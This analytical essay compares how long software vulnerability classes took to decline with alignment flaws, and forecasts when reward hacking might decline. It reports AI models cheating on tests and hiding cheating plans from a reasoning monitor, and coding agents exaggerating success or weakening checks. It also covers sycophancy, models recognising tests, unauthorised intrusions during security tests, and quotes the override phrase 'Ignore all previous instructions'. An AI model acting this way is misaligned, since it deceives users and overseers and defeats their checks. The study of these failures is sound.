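Developers can also penalise cheating during training. In 2025, OpenAI researchers tried this by having a second model read the first model's reasoning and lower its reward when that reasoning showed a plan to cheat. Under strong training pressure, the first model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer mentioned the plan. METR therefore recommends using such monitors to find faults in the scoring, then fixing those faults rather than penalising the model.

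Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. It has since used inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. This makes the other behaviours much less likely to develop. Rogero describes the method as one of the more successful mitigations, but it does not stop the cheating itself, and later work has found gaps in it.

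Mathematics also limits what a better score can achieve. Training uses an imperfect substitute for the score that measures what the designer wants. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* calls such a pair of scores unhackable if a change in behaviour that raises one can never lower the other. If the system can choose any behaviour, including random mixtures, the pair is unhackable only when one score is constant, apart from the trivial case in which both rank every behaviour the same way. A constant score is useless for training. Useful unhackable pairs exist when the system has only a limited set of behaviours, but nobody knows how to limit a general-purpose model in this way without making it much less useful.

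### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy can be a form of reward hacking in which the score is the user's approval. Perez and colleagues measured it in December 2022, which this report uses as its identification date. They used language models to write large numbers of test questions in which a user expressed an opinion, then counted how often the answer matched that opinion. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts that larger models repeated the user's preferred answer more often. In October 2023, Sharma and colleagues extended the work to longer answers from five AI assistants. The assistants adapted their answers to users' views, deferred to users on facts and repeated users' mistakes.

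The best-known case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other signals that limited sycophancy. None of its pre-release tests had specifically measured sycophancy. A few expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but users in a trial had liked the model.

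Withdrawing the update solved the immediate problem, but the earlier version was still sycophantic. Better feedback may not remove sycophancy either. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, ranging from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to finished assistants. Every base model shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt. Base models mostly did not drop a correct answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. Changes to that later training might therefore make models less likely to give in to objections, but leave much of their tendency to follow claims in the prompt.

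Newer tests measure other behaviours. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study in which asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Some of those changes may have corrected mistakes, so *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) focuses on changes from a right answer to a wrong one. It also uses a test called ELEPHANT, which includes posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A model counts as sycophantic if it says someone did nothing wrong when the forum's users blamed them, or if it says this to both sides when the same dispute is presented from each point of view.

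Even within one test, small changes in the user's wording affect a model's score. *SWAY* (2026) scored six models on such disputes, where a higher score means more sycophancy. When users stated their opinion plainly and with moderate confidence, three Claude models scored about 0.2, Gemma 0.42, and Llama and Mistral between 0.6 and 0.7. But Claude Opus scored 0.505 when the user phrased a confident opinion as a command and 0.003 when the user phrased it as a question.

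Some newer models seem less sycophantic. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, though it had a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. A test that counts only agreement would miss that problem, because a model that disagreed with everybody would get a perfect score.

### Why there is no yearly series

None of this evidence establishes a practical decline. Neither problem has a public catalogue of cases comparable to CVE, so nobody can count reports or calculate shares. Prevalence in tests is the only earlier measure with much data, and the published rates for reward hacking come from very different tests:

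| Reported | Model | Test | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | o3, before release | METR's HCAST tasks | 0.7% |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Early version of MirrorCode, used by METR | About 80% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.4 | AISI's hacking tests | 14.1% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's test with hard problems | 0.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, working alone | Vaid's faulty programming tests | 7% |
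| November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, after seeing an accepted cheat | Vaid's faulty programming tests | 94% |

Cheating rose steeply or disappeared, depending on which rows we choose. Even a single developer's reports are hard to combine. OpenAI warns that scores for its content-safety tests are generally not comparable between system cards, and it revised some of Astra's alignment tests 19 days after releasing the model.

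Developers usually test a new model alongside its predecessor, so we could try to link these comparisons into a chain, as statisticians do with prices when products change. This works only if an improvement on one test would also appear on the next. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with deliberate loopholes and found that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

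A valid series of yearly cheating rates would need the same tasks, instructions and tools every year, with older models retested whenever any of these changed. The tasks would have to stay secret so that developers could not train on them. Even then, a model might stop cheating on ordinary tasks only because it could now solve them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found cheating rates from 0% to 13.9%, but some models that behaved well on standard tasks cheated on harder versions. Impossible tasks avoid this problem because no model can pass them honestly, though a capable model may recognise them as tests.

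The method of detecting cheating would also have to stay the same, or at least have a known error rate. METR once compared two methods on the same runs of an older model. One found three cases and the other found four, with two in common. If the methods miss cases independently, the usual estimate of the total is 3 × 4 ÷ 2 = 6, one more than the five they found together. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reduces this problem by planting loopholes in 89 realistic programming tasks, so that software can detect when an agent uses one.

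Laboratory tests would need to be paired with data from real use, just as CVE records need to be paired with data on attacks. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened checks on their work, and found severe cases in nearly 2% of the sessions. Repeating that study every year with the same definitions and a similar mix of users would show whether the problem was declining in practice.

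By December 2026, reward hacking still had no remedy for the whole class, about ten and a half years after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", or ten after the boat race. Sycophancy had none either, about four years after the first systematic measurements, or three after the study of five assistants. Both intervals are still running, and all of that time counts as fix lag.

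## The intervals compared

Format-string bugs declined in about 6 years, while SQL injection had not clearly declined after 28. No published study seems to estimate the intervals for all four flaw classes together. Neuhaus and Zimmermann came closest by tracking format strings, SQL injection, cross-site request forgery (CSRF) and buffer overflows through the same records, but they calculated yearly shares, not the time since each class was identified. The table therefore combines sources that measured different things.

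| Class | Identified | Remedy for the whole class known | Decline in vulnerability records | Decline in tested applications | Decline in attacks | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format-string bugs | June 2000 (widely known) | Before 2000 | Share: 2006. Number: no clear date | Not measured | No clear date | 6 years by share |
| SQL injection | December 1998 (first description) | 1998 | No lasting decline by December 2026 | Between 2001 and 2025 | No clear date | At least 28 years by number, 3 to 27 by tests |
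| CSRF | May 2000 (web description), June 2001 (name) | June 2001 | None by mid-2025 | 2017, in OWASP's judgement | Unknown | 16 years from the name by OWASP's list, at least 24 by number |
| Memory corruption | 1988 (Morris worm), 1996 ("Smashing the Stack") | About 1960 for many applications, 2015 for low-level software | None at Microsoft by 2019 | Not measured | None by 2025 | At least 28 years from 1996 by attacks |
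| Memory flaws in Android | About 2019 (start of Google's programme) | 2015 | Share: 76% in 2019, below 20% in 2025 | Not measured | No yearly figures | About 6 years from the programme, 37 from 1988 |

For three of the four classes, a remedy was public within about 13 months of the identification date, so nearly all of the interval was delay in adopting it. Memory corruption in low-level software is the exception. Android is one organisation's part of the memory-corruption problem, not a fifth class.

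The table omits some apparent declines because they come from changes in labelling. The charts in Risk Based Prioritization's *CWE Counts* show the general label for memory-buffer errors becoming much rarer in recent years, while the more specific label "out-of-bounds write" became more common.

### A median from four classes

The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool of survival analysis, gives an estimate that takes the unfinished intervals into account. It starts with 100% of the classes undeclined. Each time a class declines, it multiplies the remaining share by

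(classes at risk − classes that decline) ÷ classes at risk

A class is at risk at a given point if it has not declined before then and its record runs at least that long. A class with no decline on record therefore counts until its record ends, and is then removed without being counted as a decline.

Suppose format string flaws declined after 6 years and CSRF after 16, while SQL injection has not finished declining after 28 years, nor memory corruption after 30. The 30 years run from 1996 to 2026, on the assumption that attacks have not declined since the 2025 data.

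| Years since identification | Classes at risk | What happens | Share still undeclined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | Format strings decline | 100% × 3/4 = 75% |
| 16 | 3 | CSRF declines | 75% × 2/3 = 50% |
| 28 | 2 | The record for SQL injection ends | 50% |
| 30 | 1 | The record for memory corruption ends | 50% |

The median is the first point at which the share is 50% or less, which here is 16 years. The exact lengths of the unfinished intervals don't affect the median as long as they are longer than 16 years. Counting memory corruption from 1988 would give the same median.

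Changing the measure for a single class can change the median substantially. By number of CVE records, CSRF has still not declined after about 25 years, which leaves format strings as the only class that has. The share of classes yet to decline then never falls below 75%, so the median is not reached. If we instead accept that SQL injection has declined in tested applications, at some point between 3 and 27 years, the median could be anywhere from 6 to 16 years.

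The interval for memory corruption also depends on the measure used. The 6-year interval for format strings is based on their share of CVE records. By that measure, buffer overflows declined too, from 19.5% in 2001 to 7.8% in 2006. Counting this as a decline after 10 years would lower the median to 10 years. But Neuhaus and Zimmermann put buffer overflows back up at 11% in 2009, so the decline may not have lasted.

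Four cases would tell us very little even if everyone agreed on the measures. Two of the four classes lasted longer than 16 years, but the four are not a random sample, because people tend to write about classes with long histories. Even if the sample were random, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion of flaw classes that last that long would run from 7% to 93%.

### Fast declines that are easy to forget

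MITRE's counts for 2001 to 2006 are a less selective sample because they include every flaw type common enough for MITRE to track. Of the 37 types, 12 had fewer records in 2006 than in 2001, even though the catalogue grew rapidly. Seven of the 12 fell by more than half. Two of those seven probably fell because MITRE had restricted or replaced the label, but the other five include some little-known flaws. For example, Windows reserves file names such as CON and AUX for devices, and a program that tried to open a file with such a name could hang. Records of this flaw fell from 15 to 2.

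PHP remote file inclusion is a larger and better documented case. PHP, a language for writing websites, has a command called include that runs the code in another file. A program might use it like this:

```php
include($folder . "/file.php");
```

PHP also accepted web addresses in place of file names. If a visitor could set the variable $folder to "http://attacker.example", the website would fetch the attacker's file and run it. An old PHP setting made this easy by letting visitors set a program's variables through the page's address.

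szii (2002) reported this problem to PHP's developers in December 2002 and asked them to change the default. They classed the report as "Not a bug". Website administrators could already protect themselves by switching off allow_url_fopen, the setting that let PHP open web addresses as files. According to the PHP Manual's *Runtime Configuration*, it had existed since version 4.0.4 and was on by default. But switching it off also stopped programs from reading remote files as ordinary data, which many of them needed to do.

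Users kept asking for a change. In July 2006, one wrote on the PHP bug tracker that the default was responsible for "a significant chunk of security holes in php apps". PHP 5.2.0 separated the two uses. It still let programs read remote files but by default no longer let them run code from those files, according to the PHP Manual's *New INI Configuration Directives*. The change was out by 14 November 2006, when a user complained on the PHP bug tracker that an include command had stopped working. In April 2007, the developers refused to add the protection to PHP 4, the older version that many websites still used.

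MITRE's counts end just as the default changed, but Neuhaus and Zimmermann tracked a similar topic, arbitrary code execution through PHP, until 2009. The table also gives their figures for SQL injection, which often affected the same kinds of applications.

| Year | Remote file inclusion, MITRE's records | Code execution through PHP, share of records | SQL injection, share of records |
|---|---|---|---|
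| 2004 | 36 | 2% | 4% |
| 2005 | 96 | 3% | 11% |
| 2006 | 913 | 11% | 10% |
| 2007 | Not counted | 8% | 8% |
| 2008 | Not counted | 3% | 17% |
| 2009 | Not counted | 2% | 10% |

Multiplying these shares by the yearly totals gives about 760 records in 2006 and 90 in 2009. The 2009 backlog may explain some of that drop, but the share had already fallen to 3% in 2008.

OWASP's *Top 10 2010-Release Notes* (2010) credit PHP's safer default with making the flaw less common. OWASP ranked it third in 2007, as "malicious file execution", and dropped it from the list in 2010. OWASP also switched that year from ranking flaws by frequency to ranking them by overall risk, so the removal is weaker evidence of a decline than the release notes' statement that the flaw had become less common. Neuhaus and Zimmermann suggest that the end of PHP 4 support in August 2007 helped by forcing websites to upgrade.

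IBM offered a different explanation, that researchers might have run out of easy targets. Its presentation about 2009 listed declines in both file inclusion and SQL injection under the heading "Disappearance of Low Hanging Fruit". But in 2008 the share of SQL injection doubled while the share of code execution through PHP fell by more than half. People were still finding easy flaws in web applications that year, which favours the change of default as an explanation.

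It is harder to rule out that 2006 was just an unusual year. MITRE linked the surge to attackers using the flaw to take over web servers and build networks of hijacked machines. By 2009 the share had only returned to its 2004 level, which could have happened once that burst of attention ended. The new default blocked the attack on servers that used it, so it probably contributed to the fall, but the figures don't show how much.

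If the decline is real, it took about 6 years counting from szii's report to 2008, or about 2 years counting from the change of default. MITRE's earliest record of the flaw dates from 2001, which would add a year to the first interval.

Since then, the flaw appears to have returned in a more limited form. MITRE's *2025 “On the Cusp”* (2025), a list of the classes just below the Top 25, ranks PHP remote file inclusion 28th, and GCVE's *CWE-98* lists 2,646 records with that label. The newest of these records describe local file inclusion in WordPress themes, where the attacker can only make the program include a file already on the server. Programmers still make the mistake of letting a visitor choose the file, but the default blocks its most dangerous use, and none of the records with this label in MITRE's 2025 data was on the KEV list.

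PHP's developers have ended other flaws by changing the language. PentesterLab's *Is PHP REALLY Getting Better?* describes an option that ran the result of a text replacement as PHP code. An attacker who controlled the replacement could take over the website, as happened with a 2005 flaw in the forum software phpBB. PHP 7.0.0 removed the option, so programs written for that version could no longer contain the flaw.

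Adding remote file inclusion, which took 6 years to decline, to the survival estimate leaves the median at 16 years. Adding a second class that declined as quickly would lower the median to 6. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many forgotten classes we find.

### Declines that reversed

Shell-command injection, also called operating-system command injection, shows the opposite problem. A shell is a program that runs typed commands. Suppose a router's connection-test page adds the address a user types to the command "ping". If the user types "192.0.2.1; reboot", the router runs both "ping 192.0.2.1" and "reboot", because the shell treats the semicolon as the end of the first command.

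In 2007 MITRE reported that three flaw types were in noticeable decline: shell-command injection, directory traversal and symbolic-link following. Shell-command injection fell from 3.8% of all records in 2001 to 0.4% in 2006, or by 36% a year. The number of shell-command injection records fell from 55 to 29 over the same period, or by 12% a year.

In the 2025 Top 25, shell-command injection ranked ninth and had 20 KEV entries, more than any other class. It also ranked first in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026), which ranks flaw classes using only vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Directory traversal was sixth in both rankings. Of the three types that seemed to be declining in 2006, only symbolic-link following was absent from MITRE's top 40 in 2025.

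Shell-command injection may never have declined much. MITRE counted 59 records in 2005, the most in any of the six years, so the entire drop came in 2006. In operating-system vendors' advisories, the count rose from 9 in 2001 to 10 in 2006. The starting figure may also be too high, because some early SQL injection records probably kept the same label as shell-command injection.

The 2025 figures also measure something different, because the KEV list records attacks, and nobody has comparable figures for 2006. Attackers may have favoured shell-command injection throughout, since it lets them run commands on the machine directly. The 2025 figures reverse the conclusion people might have drawn from the number of reports, but the flaw itself may have been about as common all along.

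Survival analysis normally treats an event as final, but a flaw class's decline may not be. An estimate made in 2006 could have wrongly counted shell-command injection as a class that had declined. Format strings are safer to count as declined, because their share of records was still low 20 years later. The decline of CSRF is less certain, because it rests on OWASP's judgement while the number of CVE records has kept rising.

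### What separates short intervals from long ones

Four features might explain why some classes declined faster than others: whether programmers can fix each mistake locally, whether software can find it, whether a secure default prevents it, and how many people have to act.

| Case | Local fix | Detection by software | Secure default | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format-string bugs, 6 years | Usually one line | Usually possible | Compiler settings in two major Linux distributions, 2011 and 2014 | C programmers and the people who package their software |
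| PHP remote file inclusion, about 6 years | One setting per server | Not needed once the default changed | In PHP itself, 2006 | PHP's developers, then server operators |
| Memory flaws in Android, about 6 years | No | Incomplete | Memory-safe languages for new code | Mainly one company |
| CSRF, 16 years or unfinished | Every form | Difficult | In frameworks, and partly in browsers | Framework authors, then developers |
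| SQL injection, unfinished by number | Usually one line | Often easy | Only in frameworks | Everyone who writes database queries |
| Memory corruption elsewhere, unfinished | No | Incomplete | None for most C and C++ | Thousands of companies and volunteers |

A local fix and easy detection are not enough to make a flaw class decline quickly. SQL injection has both, and so does shell-command injection in many cases, since a programmer can start a program directly instead of passing text to a shell. MITRE found shell-command injection less often in closed-source software for systems other than Unix, and suggested that the functions programmers usually use to start programs might explain the difference. On Unix, programmers often use system, which passes its text to a shell, while the usual Windows function, CreateProcess, starts a program without one.

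Format-string bugs and SQL injection are worth comparing because both can usually be fixed with one line of code. Every C program must be compiled, so the developers of a few compilers could add warnings about unsafe printf calls in everyone's code. There is no comparable checkpoint for SQL commands that a program assembles at run time. MITRE also noted that format-string bugs rarely let an attacker run code in languages other than C. As more new software was written for the web in other languages, a smaller proportion of programs was exposed to format-string bugs, so part of their fall in share was unrelated to the remedy.

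Major Linux distributions made the compiler warning a default only after the share of format string flaws had fallen. The warning therefore can't explain the decline, but it may help explain why these flaws stayed rare.

Remote file inclusion and SQL injection are a closer match, because both were common in small PHP applications in the same years. PHP's developers could block remote inclusion with a single setting. They also made PHP escape quotation marks automatically, but this protected much less well against SQL injection because it didn't cover numbers. A default shortens the interval only if it covers nearly every case and people leave it on.

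Android's interval was short even without a local fix. Memory-safe languages require programmers to write code differently, but one company could decide to use them for most of the new work. Microsoft's experience shows that central control helps only when the organisation uses a remedy that prevents the mistake.

These comparisons are suggestive at best. The table has only six cases and four features, and we already knew the outcomes when we chose the features. Secure defaults also tend to exist where a few people control a shared tool, so it is hard to separate the two effects. Those few people can also delay a remedy as well as speed it up. PHP's developers needed only to change one command's default behavior, but they did so almost four years after szii asked for it.

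## Do the intervals carry over to alignment?

The median of 16 years comes from software flaws, and people spent most of that time adopting remedies they already had. Reward hacking, sycophancy and prompt injection don't yet have remedies that cover each whole class. Several security specialists have argued that their field is a good guide to alignment, and other researchers have argued that it is a bad one. They mostly debated how hard alignment is, not how many years it will take, so each argument has to be applied separately to the fix lag and the adoption lag.

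### What people learned from failed fixes

Software makers understood the right remedy for cross-site scripting only after trying many wrong ones, according to elspood (2022), in *Security Mindset*, who has worked in computer security since 2000. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to include a script in one of its pages, and other visitors' browsers run it. elspood tested one organisation's website every year and kept finding the same flaw. The developers had written ever more complicated filters for the attacks in the previous year's report, and a slightly different attack got past them. The real remedy was to encode the text before sending it to a browser:

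```
what the attacker typed:   <script>steal()</script>
what the site should send: &lt;script&gt;steal()&lt;/script&gt;
```

A browser displays the second line as ordinary text instead of running it, whatever the script contains.

AI developers have also patched individual attacks. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) notes that the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override developers' instructions to OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. Stopping that phrase from working did not remove prompt injection.

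The four flaw classes only partly support elspood's account. Format strings, SQL injection and cross-site request forgery each had a public remedy within about 13 months. Developers kept writing filters against SQL injection long after that, so failed fixes lengthened the adoption lag more than the fix lag.

elspood's other lesson fits the record better. The fixes that lasted made it impossible for developers to introduce the flaw. For example, buffer overflows disappeared from web applications because the programmers no longer managed memory themselves. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the same idea with passwords. Instead of adding more protection around a file of passwords, a good designer looks for a way to check passwords without storing them at all.

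After years of work, elspood could find solutions of this kind for only about 80% of web application vulnerabilities. Many of these solutions limited what developers could do, and elspood doubted that most AI researchers could work under such limits.

### Harder to specify and harder to test

Williams-King and colleagues draw six lessons from cybersecurity for safety fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. In one, they compare reward hacking to internet routing. Network operators tell each other which routes they offer, and a dishonest one can announce a false route to divert other people's traffic. Security researchers proposed using cryptography to make routes much harder to forge.

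That remedy doesn't transfer easily to alignment. A network can check whether an operator has the right to announce a route because the question has a definite answer, but nobody has an equally complete definition of a good program or a helpful reply.

Their comparison with software testing is more convincing. Analysts often run suspicious software in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, to see what it does. Some malicious programs check for signs of a virtual machine, such as an unusually small hard drive, and behave harmlessly if they find them. GPT-6 Astra often recognizes tests, which creates a similar difficulty. This could lengthen the fix lag, because researchers might have a remedy but be unable to show that it works, or might trust one that works only in tests.

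Williams-King and colleagues also cite NASA to show that software can be extremely reliable if people pay for it. NASA spent about $30 million a year on a program of 400,000 lines that had 0.01 mistakes per thousand lines, or about 4 in total. Typical professional code has 15 to 50 per thousand lines. But NASA's engineers could write down what the program was supposed to do.

Nicholas Carlini thinks the lack of such a specification makes alignment harder than his own field, adversarial machine learning. In an image test, an altered picture of a cat should get the same label as the original. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he asks what mathematical function would equal 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Researchers have instead measured the probability that the model begins its answer with words such as "Sure, here is how to build a bomb".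 A model could avoid those words and still give the instructions.

Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose problems that don't require them to solve adversarial examples first. If he is right about how hard adversarial examples are to solve, alignment flaws would take far longer to fix than the short fix lags in software suggest. But his warning rests mainly on one field and on a demanding standard in which a single successful attack counts as failure.

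### Is there an attacker?

Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, rejects that standard for much of alignment. He denies that intuitions from computer security predict well which alignment research will be difficult or useful. He argues that most fields are unlike computer security, and that machine learning produces results that don't fit the patterns of any older field.

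Pope mainly argues that attackers adapt to security products, whereas the training process doesn't adapt to defeat a training method. A product that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost nothing, because attackers switch to the ones that work. By contrast, Pope would call a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time very close to a full solution.

He accepts that attackers matter once a model is in use, since some users try to make it misbehave. His argument therefore applies much better to reward hacking and sycophancy than to prompt injection.

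For reward hacking, though, training can make a rare failure common without any attacker. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of attempts. Cheating always earns the reward, and honest work earns it half the time. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the odds of a behaviour by its average reward, so the odds of cheating relative to honest work double:

odds of cheating after n rounds = (1 ÷ 99) × 2^n

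After seven rounds the odds of cheating are 128 to 99, so the model cheats on 56% of attempts. Real training is more complicated, but the model in OpenAI's monitoring experiment also learned to hide its cheating, even though no one was trying to defeat the monitor.

Pope responds to this kind of problem by saying that developers shouldn't reward bad actions. He admits this isn't easy, because developers often don't know exactly what a learned reward function rewards. Critics also reply that a capable AI could look for weaknesses in its developers' methods. Pope agrees that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but he doesn't think this possibility makes present training adversarial. The two sides mainly disagree about how likely ordinary training is to produce such an AI.

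Pope's objection weakens any forecast based on how long attackers kept using a flaw, such as the interval of at least 28 years for memory corruption. It applies less to the adoption lag. Programmers kept writing unsafe SQL commands because they didn't know or use the remedy, and they would have done so even without attackers.

### Who has to adopt a remedy

SQL injection could not disappear until thousands of people changed their code, because no single action could fix every website. But a few companies control the leading AI models, and most users reach those models through the companies' own servers, so a company can replace a model there without users having to install anything. For example, OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update three days after releasing it.

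Central control helps only if the people in charge want to use it, and PHP's developers were slow to use theirs. elspood found that support from an organisation's leaders was the most reliable predictor of how many security flaws its software had. One of elspood's employers threatened to fire any developer who marked a security flaw as closed without fixing it.

Companies also keep old models running, and one of these, Opus 4.8, was the weak point in Anthropic's injection test of Fable 5.1.

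Open-weight models are harder to replace because anyone can keep a copy of the published weights, and nobody can recall those copies. A safer version protects only the people who switch to it, and a skilled user can retrain a model to remove its safeguards. Adoption might resemble the slow updating of WordPress plugins more than Android's programme. But a much better model gives people a reason to switch, whereas a working C library can stay in use for decades. The adoption lag for open-weight models is therefore likely to be longer than for centrally hosted ones, but perhaps not as long as for old software.

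### Failures that people can learn from

The software record consists of failures that people survived. After the Morris worm and the MOVEit thefts, investigators could study what had happened and developers could change their software. A severe enough AI failure would leave no opportunity to find and apply a remedy.

elspood expected that alignment researchers would probably not get several real examples of each kind of failure, and thought the first one could well be fatal. For milder failures this was too pessimistic. Researchers have since collected many cases of reward hacking, and some have involved real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses several unauthorised actions by its models during security tests, including three incidents in which models got into real systems.

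Anthropic attributed these incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It had already described both problems in earlier system cards, but that had not been enough to prevent the incidents. The company could study the failures and planned an independent review with METR.

Researchers disagree about whether more capable systems will allow the same kind of learning. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticise Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares for supporting their prediction of human extinction with vague theory, parables and analogies. That is a fair objection to treating a fatal failure as established. But the software record can't establish that failures will stay survivable either, because it contains only survivable ones.

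If a fatal failure is possible, a longer interval means more years of exposure to it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a failure were 1% each year. The chance of avoiding it would be about 90% over ten years (0.99^10) and 75% over 28 years. The yearly risk would probably change as AI systems became more capable, so we can't calculate the total risk from the intervals alone.

### Can AI labour shorten the intervals?

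Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript applications, shows how much faster some repairs have become. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines of code from Zig, where programmers manage memory by hand, to Rust. The port took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. According to Willison (2026), Sumner was tired of worrying about crashes in Bun and traced its bugs to mixing automatic and manual memory management.

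Adoption was quick where one company controlled the product. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, used the Rust version from 17 June 2026. Sumner wrote that hardly anyone noticed. Willison found evidence of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code in July, when other Bun users could get it only as a test release. Sumner works for Anthropic and used an unreleased Claude model, so most projects had less favourable conditions. The port shortened the adoption lag for a remedy that already existed, Rust, so it is no evidence about how quickly AI can find a new one.

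OpenAI's figures on research tasks bear more directly on the fix lag. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks of two to four hours that its staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If AI does a fraction of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, then

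speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − fraction done by AI)

At 46%, research would go 1.85 times as fast, compared with 1.3 times in March. This estimate is rough because the tasks may not represent all research and people have to check the results. Agents can also try ideas that nobody would otherwise have had time for. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work.

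Faster research doesn't necessarily help alignment catch up, because the same agents also speed up work on more capable models. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist said no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed. He calls for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

The clearest evidence of a remaining bottleneck comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and selected organisations use AI to find software flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more marked as reported to maintainers, the people who look after each program. By that count, maintainers had fixed only 4% of the flaws Anthropic had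 reported to them.

Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure on its dashboard, 629 fixes for 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings in the project, but most of those had not reached a maintainer. Its comparison over time is more useful. Between 8 September and 2 November, the total grew by 11,813 findings while the ledger gained only 15 fixes.

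The ledger probably understates the repairs. VulnCheck found 442 CVE records that credited Anthropic, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products. Some maintainers may also have had their reports for only a few weeks. Still, Anthropic says in *Glasswing initial update* that the bottleneck is people's capacity to check and report flaws and to design and deploy fixes. False alarms add to that work. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service.

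Again, fixing flaws seems easier when one organisation owns the software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives the company's total for its own systems. Many of those issues may have been minor, so the total isn't directly comparable with the 629 fixes in other people's projects.

Anthropic expects repairs to get faster. From January 2027, it will normally give maintainers 30 days to fix a serious flaw before publishing it, and 45 days for other flaws, instead of 90. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old limit was based on how fast people write fixes, and AI models can now help. Anthropic will allow more time for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. AI can write a patch quickly in these cases, but people still have to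 agree on it and install it.

### A forecast for reward hacking

To forecast when reward hacking will decline, we need to estimate how much of the fix lag remains and how long adoption will take after that. The software record helps little with estimating the remaining fix lag. Reward hacking has already gone about ten and a half years without a remedy for the whole class, almost ten times the fix lag for three of the four software classes. The fourth, low-level memory corruption, had a longer fix lag of about 27 years.

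For something with no known typical length, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule in 1993 that uses only its age. If we are observing it at a random point in its life, then

chance that it lasts more than t further years = age ÷ (age + t)

At an age of 10.5 years, the fix lag has a 75% chance of lasting more than another 3.5 years, a 50% chance of lasting more than another 10.5, and a 25% chance of lasting more than another 31.5. The rule uses no information about AI, so these figures are a starting point to adjust.

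Android's six years are a reasonable first estimate for adoption, because that is how long it took one organisation that had a remedy and the power to apply it. Adding the two numbers gives 16.5 years from December 2026, which puts the decline in 2043. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Remaining fix lag, in years | Adoption lag, in years | Year of decline |
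|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 10.5 | 6 | 2043 |
| Remedy arrives early, by Gott's rule | 3.5 | 6 | 2036 |
| Remedy arrives late, by Gott's rule | 31.5 | 6 | 2064 |
| Total fix lag matches low-level memory corruption | 16.5 | 6 | 2049 |
| Clock starts in June 2025, with METR's tests of o3 | 1.5 | 6 | 2034 |
| Companies replace their models within a year | 10.5 | 1 | 2038 |
| Adoption takes as long as for cross-site request forgery | 10.5 | 16 | 2053 |
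| AI makes research 1.85 times as fast | 5.7 | 6 | 2038 |
| Known mitigations are enough | 0 | 6 | 2032 |

The estimated year depends most on the remaining fix lag, ranging from 2032 to 2064 as that lag varies. It ranges from 2038 to 2053 as the adoption lag varies, and the speed-up implied by OpenAI's figures makes it about five years earlier.

The fix lag is uncertain in large part because we don't know whether reward hacking can decline without a remedy for the whole class. If it can't, even 2064 may be too early, because mathematical results on unhackable scores suggest that a general-purpose model may never have a complete remedy. If it can, the better precedent is stack overflows at Microsoft, where attacks faded within about 18 years even though C still allowed the mistake. The same interval from June 2016 would put the decline of reward hacking in 2034.

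However, GPT-6 Astra's mixed test results suggest that known mitigations may not be enough. The 2032 row therefore assumes a success that nobody has yet shown outside particular tests.

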